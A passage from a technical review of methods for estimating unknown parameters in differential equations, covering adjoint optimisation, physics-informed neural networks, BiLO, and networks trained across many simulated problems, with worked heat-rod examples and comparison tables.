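4. Calculate −u′p′ at each point. This is the gradient of ½∫(u − d)² dx with respect to λ. Move λ in the opposite direction.

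Suppose the guess for the diffusivity λ is 1 everywhere but the true value is 2. With the usual source, u is sin(πx), the measurements are ½sin(πx), and p is sin(πx)/(2π²). The gradient is −½cos²(πx), so λ should rise everywhere except in the middle, where the temperature is level and no heat flows.

The method never differentiates the measurements, which can be few and scattered. It still needs regularisation to choose between cases as similar as the two rods. It also needs a reliable solver and boundary conditions. The Penn loss doesn't require boundary conditions, which are often unknown for squares cut out of a larger image, such as the chromatin regions.

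*Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems* (Jekic, Natsaridou et al., 2025) compares PINNs with a finite-element solver and numerical optimiser for inferring a fluid's viscosity from noisy data. The PINNs scaled better to more complex problems, but Jekic and colleagues say that training failures need fixing before PINNs can become more competitive on noisy inverse problems.

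Zhang, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *BiLO*, use a neural network in place of the solver. Their network takes the parameter as an input, and two optimisations run at the same time:

- The equation adjusts the network's weights, so that the output solves it for the current λ and for values close to it.
- The measurements adjust only λ.

For the first rod, the solution is sin(πx)/λ. At λ = 1, the temperature in the middle is 1, and it falls by about 0.01 for every 0.01 rise in λ. If the thermometer there reads 0.8, the estimate of λ should rise, and repeated steps take it to 1.25.

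In an ordinary PINN, the data loss also changes the weights, so the output can fit the noise. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the output can fit the noise only if some value of λ would produce that shape. When the unknown is a function, many shapes become possible, so they penalize the function's slope. They report that the method is robust to sparse and noisy data and removes the need to balance the data loss against the residual.

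This addresses a different problem from the mollifier layer. Training the network still requires spatial derivatives, and the loss also includes the derivative of the residual with respect to λ. A mollifier layer could reduce the computation needed for the spatial derivatives, but nobody seems to have tried adding one.

### Networks trained on many inverse problems

Methods that fit one data set at a time have to start again for each new one. Another approach is to simulate many cases with known parameters and train a network to predict the parameter directly from the solution. *PDEInvBench* (Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five physical systems. The table shows the average relative errors of a Fourier neural operator, a network that processes its input partly as a sum of waves. The test parameters were within the training range, in a gap left in the middle of it, or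 beyond its ends.

| Unknown | Within the range | In the gap | Beyond the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity, smooth flow | 0.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Viscosity, turbulent flow | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Dispersion of shallow-water waves | 1.5% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Reaction threshold, reaction–diffusion | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1,104% |
| Diffusion coefficient, reaction–diffusion | 2.3% | 2.9% | 229% |

Most errors are small when the parameter lies within the range. The reaction–diffusion errors outside it are so large partly because some true values are tiny. For example, an estimate of 0.06 for a true threshold of 0.005 is off by 1,100%. The other networks in the study also had errors above 100% on those two tests.

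These unknowns are all single numbers. The unknown in the fifth system is a field, the permeability of a porous material, which a convolutional network recovered with an error of 0.06%. But the permeability could take just two values, 3 and 12, so the network only had to sort points into two groups. Goel and colleagues leave fields that vary freely, like the reaction rate in chromatin, to future work.

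They recommend training the network on known parameters first, then using the equation's residual to adjust it for each new case. This second stage improved the reaction–diffusion estimates by 10% to 100% but hardly changed those for fluids. Giving the network derivatives of the solution as extra inputs helped when the data were clean, but networks without these inputs were more robust to corrupted data, as one would expect if differentiation amplifies errors.

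Three classical optimisers did worse than the Fourier neural operator on all five scalar unknowns. This is weak evidence against classical methods, because Goel and colleagues don't state what the optimisers minimised. For the reaction threshold, all three had an error of 160%, which barely varied between starting points. This suggests that the error came from the quantity they minimised.

Training across many problems takes a lot of preparation. The reaction–diffusion simulations took about a week and the training another 6.5 hours. The mollified PINN needed 335 seconds for the Penn reaction–diffusion test, so at that speed it could have fitted nearly 1,900 data sets in the same time, although the equations and hardware differ.

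### Choosing a method

The mollifier layer gives one estimate of the parameter with no measure of its uncertainty. Bayesian methods instead estimate how probable different values are. Bhartari and colleagues note that Bayesian PINNs need significant computation to do this. *Weak neural variational inference for solving Bayesian inverse problems without forward models* (2024) combines Bayesian inference with the weak form for elastography. Zhang and colleagues extend their framework to Bayesian inference in a second paper.

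The mollifier layer seems best suited to image-like data on a regular grid, when the equation is known and high-order, the parameter varies from place to place, and the boundary conditions are unknown. The table lists cases where another method would probably be better.

| Method | Data needed | Uncertainty estimates | Prefer it to a mollifier layer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak SINDy | Dense measurements on a regular grid | Not in the version described | The unknowns are a few constants, the noise is heavy, or the equation itself is uncertain |
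| Variational PINN | Measurements at any points | Only with a Bayesian extension | The solution has corners, as where two materials meet |
| Finite-difference PINN | Measurements at any points, possibly few | No | The data are clean and the equation is low-order |
| Mollified graph neural operator | The equation and many example problems; solutions are optional | No | The regions have irregular shapes and the user needs to solve many related problems |
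| Adjoint optimisation | Scattered measurements, plus boundary conditions | Only with further analysis, such as Bayesian sampling | A fast, reliable solver exists |
| BiLO | Scattered measurements, plus boundary conditions | In the Bayesian version | The solution must obey the equation closely and the data are noisy |
| Network trained on many problems | Many simulations with known parameters, plus a solution field for each new case | Not in PDEInvBench | There are thousands of similar cases within a known range |
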